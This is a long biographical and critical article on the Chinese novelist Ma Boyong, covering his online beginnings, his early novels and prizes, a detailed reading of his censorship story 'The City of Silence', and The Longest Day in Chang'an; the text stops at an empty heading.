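# Ma Boyong: From Online Writer and Science Fiction Author to Bestselling Novelist

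## Online beginnings, the first novel and the essay prizes

Ma Boyong (马伯庸, born Ma Li in Chifeng, Inner Mongolia, in 1980) is a Chinese novelist and screenwriter best known for historical suspense, which sets thriller, spy or detective plots in real historical periods. He began by writing unpaid on internet forums, published "The City of Silence", a story about censorship, in 2005, and held an office job for about ten years before turning to writing full time in 2015. *The Longest Day in Chang'an* and *The Lychees of Chang'an* then made him one of the most popular authors in the country. One or two screen adaptations of his books have come out in most years since 2018, according to *马伯庸：我会让自己慢下来* (2025), a profile in the Guiyang newspaper 贵阳日报. Another series, based on *两京十五日* ("Fifteen Days Between Two Capitals"), his novel set in the Ming dynasty, had recently aired when 沈 (2026) interviewed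 him for China Youth Daily in November 2026 (*专访马伯庸*).

### Readers before publishers

Ma's parents worked at airports, and he changed schools each time they were posted somewhere new. He has counted thirteen transfers, according to 贵阳日报, and they left him with hardly any close classmates. He looked for friends online when he could afford the connection, which was rarely. The rest of the time he reread the few books at home, and when he had finished them he told himself stories.

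Ma Boyong began writing online soon after Chinese online literature emerged. It started in bulletin-board posts around 1996, according to 新周刊's *AI时代，网络文学还能“手搓”吗？* (2026), a magazine feature on the field's first thirty years. Any user could start a thread, and anyone else could reply. Novels ran there in free instalments; paid subscription, at about 0.03 yuan per thousand characters, came later. A student could therefore post something funny without having to persuade an editor, but would not be paid for it. A good piece could attract replies, and readers would then copy it to other forums.

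Other forums and some print publications picked up many of Ma's early commentaries, popular histories and comic sketches, according to 萌娘百科, a fan-written encyclopedia and so a less reliable source than Ma's own interviews. One title it lists promises to reveal the cruel nature of class struggle through Doraemon, the robot cat of the Japanese children's cartoon. Another borrows the title of a Haruki Murakami novel for a solemn character study of the Calabash Brothers, the heroes of a Chinese animated series. Both pieces treat a silly subject in a grave manner, and the joke only works if the writer gets that manner exactly right. Ma had practised it at secondary school. *我写的是当下人们的奋斗* (2020), a profile in the Shanghai evening paper 新民晚报, recounts that he ghostwrote applications to the Communist Youth League and "thought reports", the written self-examinations that go with political membership.

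Accounts of when this started differ by two years because they date different things. 新民晚报 gives 1997 for the first of the published parodies, when Ma was still in his teens, but does not specify where they appeared. *马伯庸：从历史中寻找灵光，在作品中留下“指纹”* (石 and 岳, 2024), an interview for a Zhengzhou newspaper, gives 1999 for his writing on small internet forums, which fits the statement in 贵阳日报 that he began posting at university. If the fan encyclopedia is right that he first went online in 1998, the earliest parodies must have circulated some other way.

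Ma's pen name also came from a forum. On a small board about seafaring, he had East Asia as his domain and wanted a Chinese name to match, so he took one he half remembered, Cao Boyong. He told 贵阳日报 that he liked its sound and its meaning, with *bo* for "great" and *yong* as in the Confucian "golden mean", not "mediocre", which the same character can also mean. When he later needed a name to publish under, he replaced Cao with his own surname. Ma says the name has nothing to do with Qu Yuan's father, although educated readers have traced it to the opening lines of *Li Sao*, the long poem attributed to Qu Yuan, in which the speaker calls his late father "Boyong". The speaker also refers to himself with a pronoun later reserved for the emperor, so fans reasoned that a Boyong must be royalty. 萌娘百科 gives this as one explanation for Ma's nickname, "the Prince". Ma found out only after choosing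 the name that a Yuan dynasty poet, Ma Zuchang, had also used Boyong.

Even so, according to the Shanghai daily 文汇报 (2016), Ma does not accept the label "online literature" for his books and prefers to speak of literature written with "internet thinking". By this he means that author and readers choose each other, since he writes what interests him and people with the same interest gather round it. The distinction fits his early years reasonably well, because his forum pieces were free and mostly short, whereas paid subscription by the thousand characters rewards length and daily output. He also still seeks the blunt judgment of strangers that he had on the forums. Ma told 石 and 岳 that he does not show drafts to his family because they cannot be objective. Instead, friends pass each manuscript to "trial readers" who do not know who wrote it, and he revises in response to their comments.

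### *The Wind from Longxi*

In 2004 Ma was close to graduating from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, miserable over his thesis and wanting to write something else. He told the magazine 新民周刊 in 2023 that he had two books within reach: Chen Shou's *Records of the Three Kingdoms* and a collection by the English thriller writer Frederick Forsyth. The *Records*, written in the third century, is the standard history of the decades when the states of Wei, Shu and Wu fought over what remained of the Han empire. Chinese readers know the period from novels, storytellers and games. Ma checked earlier fiction about it and found battles and court intrigue, but apparently no spies. He then wrote *The Wind from Longxi* (风起陇西), a novel about Shu's secret agents and their underground war against its rivals. He has since called the book, in essence, "a product of escape".

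Ma argues that the spies are plausible because large events in the histories presuppose intelligence work that nobody wrote down. Before the battle of Guandu in the year 200, for example, the warlord Cao Cao burned the grain that his enemy Yuan Shao kept at Wuchao, and somebody must have told him it was there. The best spies leave no name behind, so a novelist has plenty of room to invent them.

Ma's interest in historical fiction went back further. In high school he read Dumas's account of how *The Three Musketeers* grew out of an old volume of memoirs, and at university Henryk Sienkiewicz's *The Knights of the Cross* showed him, to his surprise, what a novel could do with history, according to 贵阳日报. Forsyth's influence is easier to guess at than to document, since Ma names no single title. But Forsyth's most famous book, *The Day of the Jackal*, follows a plot to assassinate Charles de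 Gaulle, and its readers know from the first page that de Gaulle survived. In *The Wind from Longxi*, Ma also had to create suspense for readers who already knew the historical outcome.

The novel is set against the failed northern campaigns that Zhuge Liang, the chancellor of Shu, led against Wei between 228 and 234. Ma's rule for writing about such events is "large events true, small matters free" (大事不虚，小事不拘), which he explained to 石 and 岳 using this book as an example. No invented agent can win the war for Zhuge Liang, so the suspense has to come from something other than the result. Within the recorded outcome, the author may add a second story to show what the record leaves unclear, in this case the state of mind of Zhuge Liang and the people of Shu before the army marched. Ma also holds that a spy story persuades only if the characters serve something larger than themselves. One of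 his examples is a minor Shu official set on restoring the Han, whose story reads differently to someone who knows that the restoration never came.

Ma told 新民周刊 (2023) that he wants history that is logical but not wholly factual, in which a person may never have done the thing but could have. His example is the banquet at Hongmen in 206 BC, where the general Xiang Yu had his rival Liu Bang at his mercy and let him go, only to lose the empire to him later. Ma points out that Xiang Yu was 26 and already at the top of the world. Liu Bang, by Ma's reckoning, was 51, low-born and poorly armed, a cringing old man in the lower seats, so killing him would hardly have seemed worth the trouble. A novelist can build a scene on this explanation, though no historian could present it as an established finding.

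The test is loose because the author decides what a character could have done. In the same interview, Ma concedes that readers bring modern moral standards to the past and that a novelist has to allow for them. The rule fixes outcomes but leaves the author fairly free to invent motives. It allows less freedom with the physical world, as Ma learned from a mistake. He had described Hanzhong, the base of Zhuge Liang's campaigns, as though it lay on the dry yellow loess of northern Shaanxi. A friend from Hanzhong protested that the place was green enough for people to call it a "little Jiangnan", after the lush country south of the Yangtze. Ma went to look, saw that the friend was right and corrected the text for a new edition. His account, given in 新民周刊, is hard to reconcile with the praise of the critic Li Guangyi, who told 文汇报 in 2016 that Ma had walked Zhuge Liang's route while writing the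 novel. Ma's version is more credible, because it is less flattering to him and an author who had walked the route would not have got the landscape wrong.

He now says the book is immature and careless about many details. It was valuable to him because he finished it and because it taught him how to look for gaps in the record and write about minor people in a great upheaval.

The first edition, from China Ocean Press, is dated January 2006, which is the date to cite, although Ma told 石 and 岳 that the book came out in 2005 and 贵阳日报 gives the same year. The gap may be only a few weeks. The Zhengzhou interviewers put Ma's age at publication at 25, he turned 25 late in 2005, and an author can easily have a copy of a book dated January in December. The year 2005 is also used loosely for the start of Ma's career as a novelist. 新民晚报 says he began writing novels that year, but he had started this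 book in New Zealand in 2004. The 2011 edition, the only one listed in JonC's *Ma Boyong*, an entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, is a reissue. A television version followed in 2022.

### The office years

Ma's first novel did not earn him a living. He had studied business, and he joined the marketing department of a foreign company, where he stayed for about ten years. He told an audience in Xi'an in 2026 that the product was electrical transformers (刘 and 方, 2026, *“旅人”马伯庸*). He wrote when he could during working hours, and enjoyed it partly because he was supposed to be working. Speaking to 贵阳日报, he called this *moyu*, literally "feeling for fish", which is slang for loafing on the job. He still advises beginners to find a job first, because he believes that once writing has to pay the rent, it becomes less enjoyable and the work suffers.

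Because he didn't depend on sales, he could also write whatever he liked, and in these years he wrote science fiction, ghost stories, fantasy and historical detective fiction. *She Died on QQ*, whose title refers to the Chinese messaging service, is dated January 2006, like his first novel. A year later he published a mock history in which a fleet of the Shang dynasty, China's Bronze Age kingdom, conquers the Maya. For 2012 alone, JonC lists an account of the Japanese invasion of Korea in 1592, a two-volume Three Kingdoms novel and, with Yan Naichuan, a nonfiction book on how the telegraph came to China, which draws clear parallels with the internet. The first of the *Antique Bureau* thrillers (古董局中局), about the authentication of antiques, also appeared that year. JonC writes that Ma's narratives "walk an entertaining line between fiction and fact", a description that also fits the forum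 parodies.

The obvious place to publish science fiction was *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), a Chengdu monthly that dates from 1979 and took its present name in 1991. It lost its state funding after 1983, when a political campaign against "spiritual pollution" abruptly ended a boom in the genre, but it survived and became what The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *China* calls the field's journal of record. Most leading Chinese science fiction writers of the 2000s published there. Its circulation peaked at up to 400,000 copies because, by coincidence, it had just run material on memory transplants when the 1999 national university entrance examination set that subject as its essay topic. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction wrongly dates this to 1989. The magazine also runs the Galaxy Award (银河奖, or Yinhe Award), the country's chief science fiction prize, which it founded with another magazine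 in 1986 and has given every year since 1991. It published Ma's "The City of Silence" in its May 2005 issue, some months before his first book came out.

### The two essay prizes

In 2010, Ma gained recognition from outside genre fiction when he won a People's Literature prize. The monthly *People's Literature* (人民文学), which awards the prize, belongs to the official Chinese Writers Association and has been central to the literary establishment since 1949. In 2012 he won the Zhu Ziqing prize, named after one of the best-loved Chinese essayists of the twentieth century.

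Both prizes were for essays. The Zhu Ziqing prize is given only for essays, and 新民晚报 specifies that the other was the People's Literature prize for essays. The winning piece in 2010 was "风雨《洛神赋》" ("Wind and Rain over the *Rhapsody on the Luo River Goddess*"), if 萌娘百科 is right. It is about a poem by Cao Zhi, a prince of Wei, that describes a meeting with a river goddess. Neither 新民晚报 nor 复旦大学 (2023), the newspaper of Fudan University in Shanghai, names the piece that won the second prize. 复旦大学 also lists a Mao Dun prize for new writers.

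The Chinese category *sanwen* is wider than the English "essay" and includes most literary prose that is neither fiction nor drama. It was a natural fit for Ma, who had written popular history and comic essays on the forums. The prizewinning piece also resembles his novels, and fans group it with *The Wind from Longxi* as "suspense of the textual-research type". By 2010 Ma had been publishing novels for four years, but the establishment honoured his short prose, in a form it already respected, so the prizes are poor evidence that it had accepted his thrillers.

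Ma gained official standing over time. By 2025 he was a member of the Chinese Writers Association, held the first-grade professional title for literary writers and taught part-time at Nanjing University, according to 贵阳日报. He has been careful not to claim historians' approval as well. When he lectured at Fudan in April 2023, to a hall with extra seats in the aisles, he told the audience that he had been nervous about discussing history at a university with so many distinguished historians, but had relaxed when he found out that the lecture was in the journalism school.

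## "The City of Silence" and the other science fiction

"The City of Silence" (寂静之城) is a short story about a programmer in a country where citizens may use only the words on an official list. *Science Fiction World* published it in May 2005. Most of the magazine's readers were schoolchildren and university students, according to "Healthy Words," an August 2014 ChinaFile article by the journalist Alec Ash.

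"The City of Silence" is not among the listed winners of the magazine's Galaxy Award, which for 2005 were Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, Wang Jinkang's "Ultimate Explosion" and Chang Jia's "Kunlun Mountains". The lists are incomplete, so Ma may have received some lesser honour.

### Arvardan and the Talking Club

The story is set in 2046, when people live almost entirely online. Arvardan (some reviewers write Arvardian) lives alone, works as a programmer and misses the free-flowing online discussions he remembers from years before. So he applies for access to the state's bulletin-board system (BBS), the same kind of forum on which Ma began writing. He has to leave his rooms to finish the application, and Black Gate's *A to Z Reviews* points out that this rare outing lets Ma show the city.

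In the Hungarian edition of the story, hosted by the online library Terebess, Arvardan had hoped that the BBS forums would be a little more open than the world outside. He finds them more stifling, because the authorities follow every keystroke and mouse movement. He could not even choose his own user name.

Then he remembers that faint indentations on his official papers had spelled out the word "titles". He puts five emails from the Department of Web Security in the order the indentations suggest and reads the first word of each title. Together, the words direct him to an administrative forum for new users. There he notices that the moderator spells his name "Micheal" and that several other users have misspelled names too. He sorts the first words of their post titles by the numbers in the user names and gets an appointment for every Sunday in Suite B on the fifth floor of Simpson Tower.

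The woman who opens the door works at the BBS counter, and he knows her voice. He says only "titles". If she reported him, the police would arrest him for loitering, an offence only slightly less serious than using a sensitive word. Instead she leads him to a bedroom behind a lead-grey curtain and welcomes him to the Talking Club, whose members meet there once a week to say whatever they like.

The four members have each chosen a name to replace the one in the state's files. Artemis is the woman from the counter. Lancelot, an engineer at the power company, wants to bring his two small children, who are learning to talk and have never heard a normal conversation. Wagner polices the internet for a living, and Duras edits a newspaper. When Artemis asks Arvardan what he would most like to do, he shouts an obscenity he has been holding back for days, and Wagner proposes adopting it as the club's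 oath. They sing, tell jokes and listen to Duras recite George Orwell's *1984* from memory, since no copy survives and writing one out would be too dangerous. According to ChinaFile, they also have sex with one another.

### How the censorship works

The censors in "The City of Silence" began by banning particular words. As the conflict between the state and individuals grew worse, Black Gate recounts, they moved to the List of Healthy Words, which contains the only words that citizens may use. When a word is banned, speakers can turn to a homophone, a misspelling or a harmless term that friends will understand, and officials have to discover each substitute before they can ban it. With a list of permitted words, any new coinage is already illegal, even if officials don't know what it means.

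Old words can still carry new meanings, however. The club's invitation consists entirely of words from official notices and forum posts. The message depends on which words the reader picks out and in what order, which no vocabulary list can regulate. Lancelot, who devised the puzzle, regards it as an entrance examination as well as a precaution. Wagner adds that the BBS is the right place for it, because anyone who still applies for access probably misses the past and wants something new. But the method is slow and has brought the club only two recruits, Duras and then Arvardan.

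Machines do most of the daily enforcement. Everyone has to wear a Listener, a device at the ear that beeps when the wearer uses a forbidden word. People pause between words so that the device can follow them, and out of habit Arvardan still does so in his first sentences in the club, although the curtain blocks the signal. JonC notes that browsers open only approved sites. Paper books have disappeared, and Wagner explains that the authorities prefer electronic ones because a search-and-replace command can remove unhealthy words, whereas correcting printed copies would take an eternity.

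Officials screen applicants for the BBS, watch the traffic and make the arrests. Arvardan had imagined the internet police as cold and expressionless, but Wagner is a stout man with a curled moustache who uses his staff privileges to get cigars and opera. He calls himself an ordinary person allowed a few more sensitive words than others. He also obtained the curtains, and he and Artemis use their access at work to plant the clues. Wagner tells the others that nobody can send a secret message online any more because the regulators would see it, yet he managed it himself because he is one of the regulators. The idea that people can despise a system and serve as its agents at the same time is probably the least Orwellian in the story, and Rodriguez singles it out in *Science Fiction in Literature*, a lesson plan for American high schools.

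The list of permitted words loses a word every day, and Arvardan uses it as a calendar. When the seventh word has gone, he knows it is Sunday. Wagner thinks the authorities want only fools to survive, because a society of fools is fairly stable. Lancelot says that people who live under constant prohibition lose the ability to think or express themselves and eventually go mad, as one of his colleagues did and as Arvardan had seen a man do at a bus stop the week before. The club's puzzle also suggests a practical reason for shrinking the list. If any permitted word can become part of a code, there is always a case for removing one more.

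At that rate the list will end up empty and the population will have no lawful speech, which is the silence of the title. Arvardan cannot expect rescue either. A larger resistance eventually appears, but Black Gate calls it distant and ineffectual.

ChinaFile describes another Chinese satire, posted on social media by an internet user, that imagines similarly extreme censorship. An upgrade to the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, becomes self-aware and starts censoring keywords uncontrollably. The government sets up a ministry to resist the software but fails, and by 2025 the only term left online is "sensitive word". In Ma's story, by contrast, the authorities decide what to remove, and the machines enforce their decisions without rebelling.

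### New York and the Capital of the State

The Chinese version is set in an alternative New York. In *Why Is Chinese Sci-Fi Everywhere Now?*, a New York Times profile of the translator Ken Liu, Alter (2019) writes that Ma chose this setting to avoid directly evoking China's own suppression of free speech. This is self-censorship, in which an author or publisher changes a text in advance so that the authorities will have no reason to object. Alter writes that Liu and Ma worked together on the English version to restore what Ma had originally wanted to convey, and New York became "the Capital of the State".

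The story's New York setting was a thin disguise. JonC observes that Ma's New York has dust storms, which are common in Beijing but not in Manhattan. The published story, which is about hiding a message in approved words, thus used its weather to hint at its real setting.

It is less clear how much difference the new setting made. Alter says that it made the similarities to Chinese censorship more explicit, and Black Gate goes further, saying that it shifted the criticism from the West to China. But the revision removes America without clearly moving the story to China. The meeting place is still Simpson Tower. Arvardan picks Wang Er as his name for the club and explains that he once had a Chinese friend whose stories always had a hero called that. This explanation makes sense for a New Yorker but is rather odd for a citizen of a disguised China. Chinese readers would also have known Wang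 Er as the recurring hero of the novelist Wang Xiaobo, so the name works as a local joke in either setting. "The State" could be anywhere, and English-speaking readers who know that the author is Chinese will usually assume it is China.

Ken Liu, an American programmer and lawyer who became a science fiction writer, was born in Lanzhou and moved to California at the age of 11. He told Alter that Chinese authors often write ambiguously on purpose, and that he asks them how explicit they want him to be. In the best-known case, *The Three-Body Problem*, Liu Cixin's Chinese publisher had moved the Cultural Revolution scenes to the middle of the novel, where they would be less conspicuous to censors. Ken Liu suggested putting them back at the beginning, and Liu Cixin replied that he had originally wanted the book that way. In both cases the English text is arguably closer to the author's intention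 than the published Chinese one. But Liu Cixin had reluctantly accepted a publisher's change, while Ma, by Alter's account, had chosen his setting himself.

### From a blog to *Invisible Planets*

Ma was one of the first authors Liu translated. Liu's own list of published translations begins with a Chen Qiufan story from August 2011, and the next two entries are by Ma. "Mark Twain Robots" came out that September in *TRSF*, a special publication of MIT's *Technology Review*. "The City of Silence" followed on the World SF Blog in November and December, three years before the translation of *The Three-Body Problem* made Chinese science fiction widely known abroad.

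Lavie Tidhar then reprinted it in the third *Apex Book of World SF*. Author Wars' bibliographic listing, *The City of Silence*, records editions of that anthology in 2014 and 2015. In November 2016 the story appeared in *Invisible Planets*, Liu's anthology of contemporary Chinese science fiction, published by Tor in the United States and Head of Zeus in Britain. Most English-language discussion of the story dates from the release of *Invisible Planets* or later.

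In China the story found new readers for a different reason. In the summer of 2013 the authorities introduced measures against "rumor spreading" on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service, as part of a wider crackdown on web freedom. A year later, Ash noted that people had since reposted "The City of Silence", by then eight or nine years old, in various places online. Those who shared it evidently thought it described their own situation, regardless of which city Ma had named. Their reposts are better evidence of how Chinese readers understood the story than anything in the English reviews.

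### How far the story is about China

The obvious reading of "The City of Silence" is that Ma was attacking Chinese censorship, and the dust storms, the reposting and above all Alter's account of what Ma and Liu restored are good evidence for it. But in *China Dreams*, his introduction to *Invisible Planets*, Liu names the story as one that Western readers will be tempted to treat as "a straightforward attack on China's censorship apparatus", and he urges them to resist. He considers it arrogant at best and dangerous at worst to imagine that Chinese writers have the political concerns a Western reader would like them to have, and he says these writers are also addressing humanity as a whole.

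The warning deserves some weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the introduction, in which Liu characterises Ma by his "overt, wry political metaphors". It may also be partly protective. Liu told Alter that he worries about his authors' safety and tries not to say anything that would cause them trouble, and she found him evasive only when she asked about the politics of his translations. He would therefore have reason to play down a political reading even if he thought it correct.

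JonC reaches a similar conclusion without guessing what Ma meant. Invasive filters, browsers restricted to approved sites and forums that vet their members would fit a dystopia about any developed country. Treating the satire as specifically Chinese could therefore be "orientalist and overly hopeful", the hope presumably being that such things happen only in China. This seems right about the technology but is less persuasive about the official language, whose "healthy" words and "appropriate authorities" sound much more like Beijing in 2005 than Washington. A reader can accept that the story began as a satire on China and still find that it applies elsewhere.

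Ma makes the story's debt to Orwell obvious. Part of Arvardan's internet access code is 1984, which he doesn't know is also the title of a book. Newspeak, the official language in Orwell's novel, loses words with each edition of its dictionary so that disloyal thoughts will become impossible to express, and the List of Healthy Words shrinks in the same way every day. The romance between Arvardan and Artemis parallels that of Winston and Julia, and begins while Duras is reciting the scene in which Julia slips Winston a note saying that she loves him. According to Black Gate, Ma could have made his point without the novel, though its reputation strengthens the warning.

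Ma adds an argument about technology. Wagner says that Orwell foresaw totalitarianism but not technical progress, since the people in Orwell's novel could still pass each other a note. In Arvardan's world the authorities have pushed everyone onto a network where they can read everything, and the Listener monitors whatever communication remains. Wagner concludes that "technology is neutral", in the English wording that Rodriguez gives his students, but that it makes a free society freer and a totalitarian one more repressive. The claim is too simple, because it assumes that every society is already either free or totalitarian and that technology never turns a free one into a totalitarian one. Still, it was useful in 2005, when many people expected the internet to weaken censorship more or less by itself.

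In *Digital China* (2025), Jessica Imbach discusses the story in an essay on Liu Cixin's early novel *China 2185*. She emphasizes that most of the citizens live in silence and solitude and acquiesce in control by the state's computers and listening systems. This explains two details that a reading centred on the word list can miss. Arvardan keeps speaking in the approved manner after Artemis has told him that nobody can hear, and the streets are empty although nobody has forbidden people to go out.

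A reader may also fairly complain that the characters are thin. Each member of the club gets an age, a job and a couple of preferences. Artemis dislikes cockroaches and spiders, Lancelot's children love lemon sweets, and Duras is fond of cats and dogs. This is partly defensible, since people who never converse might well introduce themselves as if filling in a form, and Arvardan cannot think of a hobby because he has never had to consider the question. But that defence hardly applies to Artemis, who is beautiful, pours the drinks and puts a reassuring hand on Arvardan's shoulder. Ma gives her little life apart from Arvardan's interest in her.

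### Comedy, alternate history and the stars

Little of Ma's other science fiction is as bleak. "The First Emperor's Games" (秦始皇的假期), which Liu translated for his 2019 anthology *Broken Stars*, starts from the idea that China's first emperor was addicted to video games. The humor is much like that of Ma's forum parodies, but it is harder for readers outside China to follow than "The City of Silence" because so much of it depends on Chinese internet culture and ancient history. In his introduction, quoted by Alter, Liu advises some readers to make "liberal use of Wikipedia".

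The mock history of the Shang fleet and the Maya is similar. JonC traces some of its themes to Erich von Däniken, the Swiss author who argued that visitors from space had shaped ancient civilisations, and counts it among Ma's wilder speculations. Ma imitates such books by presenting a wild conjecture as suppressed history. Unlike his historical thrillers, the work departs from the recorded outcome.

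JonC also argues that Ma uses alternate history to disguise political commentary that would otherwise risk censure. That is plausible, but JonC does not say which passages do this, and a comedy about an emperor at a games console may have no political meaning. The novelist Chan Koonchung told Ash that Chinese intellectuals had long used history as a fable about the present and that a younger generation was using science fiction instead. Ma has written both, and "The City of Silence" is by far his clearest use of science fiction for this purpose.

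In a 2023 discussion printed in the Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊), Ma said that some science fiction can be down-to-earth and familiar, but that the genre must ultimately rest on humanity's gaze towards the stars. He gave politics no special place in this account of the genre's purpose. His favourite example is *Dragon's Egg*, by the American physicist Robert Forward, about creatures that evolve on a neutron star whose surface gravity is 67 billion times the Earth's. They live so fast that, as Ma tells it, they overtake humanity within a few years of learning science from a visiting human crew. They then appear before the astronauts like gods, thank them and decline to hand over their new technology too easily, in case it harms human civilisation.

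Ma judges a story mainly by whether it gives readers a feeling or a surprise from outside their own experience and sends their imagination far away. He accepts several ways of doing this, including Liu Cixin's cold rationality and the close description of a society. "The City of Silence" takes the latter approach, but it fits his standard only loosely, because anyone who had used a Chinese forum in 2005 would have recognised the blocked words and the nervous moderators. Its surprise comes from taking a familiar rule much further than its makers had.

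## The Longest Day in Chang'an and the move to historical suspense

Ma's first big popular success was *Antique Bureau*, also known in English as *The Deception of Antiques*, a four-volume series about fakes published between 2012 and 2015. Its hero, Xu Yuan, keeps a small antique shop in Beijing. In the first book, a Japanese owner offers to return a Tang dynasty Buddha's head to China, and Xu has to find out whether it is genuine. The answer also matters to his family, because the authorities shot his grandfather as a traitor for selling the head. *Writer Ma Boyong blends Chinese history and imagination to transport modern readers* (2024), a South China Morning Post profile, dates Ma's wide popularity to this first volume.

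Ma learned to sustain a plot by writing the series. A forum parody, or a story like "The City of Silence", rests on one idea and ends once the author has worked it out. A hunt for a forgery can last for hundreds of pages because every object has had earlier owners, any of whom may have lied. The hero can also return, as Xu Yuan does in the second volume, where he goes after the most famous Chinese scroll painting, *Along the River During the Qingming Festival*.

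Ma treats historical research much like detective work, and 新民晚报 traces the suspense in both the antiques books and *The Longest Day in Chang'an* to this habit. When Ma visited Nanjing, people told him that the first Ming emperor, troubled by rats on the islands of Xuanwu Lake, had killed an old man named Mao because the name sounds like the word for "cat", and had then built him a temple. Ma had never heard the story, so he looked for the records. He found that the emperor had no connection with the temple and had not killed any Old Man Mao. In an *Antique Bureau* plot, the hero similarly checks a good story that somebody has told about an old object.

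### Leaving the office

Ma left his job in 2015, the year the series ended. He had worked for the French energy company Schneider Electric for ten years, according to SCMP. He announced his decision on Weibo, writing that he was already 35 and wanted to try a free and undisciplined life, 贵阳日报 reports. He had also found the work repetitive and fiddly. Four volumes of a bestselling series must have made it easier to resign, though he does not mention money.

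Ma told 石 and 岳 that he now reaches his studio at about half past seven in the morning and writes until five, which he admits is no different from having a job. He refuses to let editors draw up schedules for him because, he told 贵阳日报, writing becomes work once it has a plan, and sooner or later the interest goes. He likes to write in cafés, departure lounges and the back rows of university classrooms, where a teacher once mistook him for a student sitting in on the course and called on him. He also goes back to his old company, or to friends' companies, and sits at somebody's desk for a while to find out what people there want and fear.

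The effect of resigning on Ma's output is less clear. 贵阳日报 describes a steep rise, to an average of one book a year. But Ma had published several titles in 2012 while still employed, and more than three years passed between *The Longest Day in Chang'an* and his next big historical novel, *Fifteen Days Between Two Capitals*, in July 2020. If full-time writing changed anything at first, it was probably the scale of his books and the amount of research behind them, more than their number.

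### Why history

After writing in several genres during his office years, Ma settled on history for reasons that he says have to do with both himself and the material.

Ma's personal reason for turning to history was age. He told 贵阳日报 that people's interests narrow as they get older, and that with more experience of life he understood history better and could use it to express more of his thoughts. He has joked that middle-aged men inevitably try to extract laws from history and lessons from life. As a teenager he liked the heroes and conspiracies of the Three Kingdoms, but the more he read, the more he noticed how unfairly the people at the bottom were treated. He complains that nearly all recorded history concerns emperors, ministers and generals.

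The other reason is practical. He told 石 and 岳 that history is a background, not a genre, and that a novelist can set romance, suspense or even science fiction against it. He does not expect to run out of ideas, because he has five thousand years of Chinese civilisation to draw on. On this account, he continued to write in other genres after turning to history, and his books fit that description fairly well. He told 新民周刊 that only *The Wind from Longxi* is strictly a spy novel and that most of the rest are suspense, or "realist suspense".

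Both reasons leave out the market, which may also have mattered. Historical suspense had already sold, and film and television companies wanted more of it.

### From a game to a serial

*The Longest Day in Chang'an* (长安十二时辰) grew out of an answer Ma posted on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. A user had asked about the setting of *Assassin's Creed*, a video game in which players climb over the rooftops of historical cities. Ma replied with a piece of script in which an eagle crosses a clear sky above Chang'an, the Tang capital, whose 108 wards lie below like a chessboard. The scene became the basis for the novel's opening, according to 文汇报, which covered the book in April 2016 while Ma was still posting it on Weibo. By then, single chapters had passed 850,000 views, counting only his original posts.

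Ma had previously used Weibo mostly to give away a few chapters of finished novels. This time he posted the book as he wrote it, so readers could influence it. One reader suggested naming the chapters after the hours of the day. From the third chapter on, Ma added maps of the city to help readers who had lost track of the characters. He also posted a Tang tale about the statesman Li Bi, one of the two leads, as supplementary reading.

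*The Longest Day in Chang'an* is as close as Ma has come to online literature, a label he rejects. *From History to Fantasy* (2026), a guide to five popular fiction writers in the magazine The World of Chinese, includes him but adds that he is "not, strictly speaking, a web novelist". The novel's prose supports that judgment. Web novels are usually quick to read, but a passage of under a hundred Chinese characters in this book may contain six or seven Tang terms, such as *guosuo* for a travel pass. Readers also have to learn to tell an official's rank from the colour of his robe and the fish-shaped pouch at his belt.

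The printed novel came out in two volumes, one dated 2016 and the other 2017, which is why sources disagree about the year.

### The clock and the walls

The title means "the twelve *shichen* of Chang'an". A shichen is a traditional unit of two hours, so twelve of them make a day. The story begins on the fourteenth day of the first lunar month of 744, the eve of the Lantern Festival, and runs through the night into the festival. A band of Turkic fighters, the Wolf Guards, has slipped into the capital to destroy it. Li Bi, the young official in charge of the city's security bureau, tries to capture them and fails. He then takes Zhang Xiaojing, a condemned former soldier and policeman who killed his superior, out of prison. Zhang has twelve shichen to stop the attack. Each of the 24 chapters covers half a shichen, or one hour.

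Ma has compared his method to a sandwich, according to SCMP. The top layer is recorded history, here the reign of Emperor Xuanzong and his real officials. The bottom layer is daily life, including women's make-up and the way craftsmen built lanterns. The invented plot goes in between. As in *The Wind from Longxi*, readers know the outcome, since Chang'an was still standing in 745, but they don't know who will survive or what Zhang will have to do.

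Most of the difficulty in Zhang's search comes from the city. Tang Chang'an held about a million people on 84 square kilometres, according to Hong Kong's Education Bureau, and the poet Bai Juyi compared its rows of houses to a go board. Each ward had its own wall and gates. On ordinary nights guards shut the gates at dusk and patrols cleared the avenues, but for the Lantern Festival the court lifted the curfew and people went out to see the lights. During the day, the guards can trap the fugitives by sealing their ward if they know which of the hundred wards it is, but they lose that option after dark because the gates stay open.

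In the television version, Zhang faces both the deadline and the city's walls around noon in the sixth episode. Each episode covers half an hour, so this one begins two and a half hours into the story. Walls divide the city into wards, and Zhang has no time to search them one by one, so he goes to Ge Lao, who controls the underworld of one ward and hears things that officials do not. According to Apple TV's summary of *The Longest Day in Chang'an*, Ge Lao will help only if Zhang hands over a mole, and Zhang ends the episode without the support of the men he was counting on. Zhang could look for another source if he had a week, but he has to weigh one man's life against the hours he would lose without Ge Lao's help. The attackers also have trouble finding their way, and in the previous episode the assassin Yu Chang steals a map.

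Ma planned the novel by picturing the whole city and then placing each conflict and secret at a suitable point in it, according to an article on Chang'an in 新民周刊. Timing the events was harder because people in the Tang didn't measure time in minutes. Ma told the same magazine that older Chinese fiction uses phrases like "several days later", which he thinks reflects the slower pace of life. He wanted finer divisions without using modern units, so his characters measure time by the burning of an incense stick or a snap of the fingers.

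He traces the countdowns to his childhood. His family moved many times, making long journeys with several changes of train, and he often had to jump down and run through an underpass or over a footbridge to the next platform. He told 贵阳日报 that if he was a few steps too slow, he might miss the connection, which would ruin every later plan. To pass the time on the train, he noted the names of the stations and sometimes marked them on a map.

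The fear has stayed with him. When he walks his son the roughly four kilometres to school, he divides the route into a dozen or more points and knows at each one how many minutes remain. He tells himself not to time his plots so tightly but does it anyway, because he hears a countdown as he writes. He calls this a "lucky curse" because readers who live by deadlines get into the story quickly.

The explanation is believable, and it accounts for the maps as well as the clock. But he gave it in 2025, nine years after the serial, and it cannot be complete. A reader proposed the chapter titles, and the American television series *24* had already made the idea of a man rescuing a city in 24 hourly instalments familiar, so readers immediately compared the two.

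### The series

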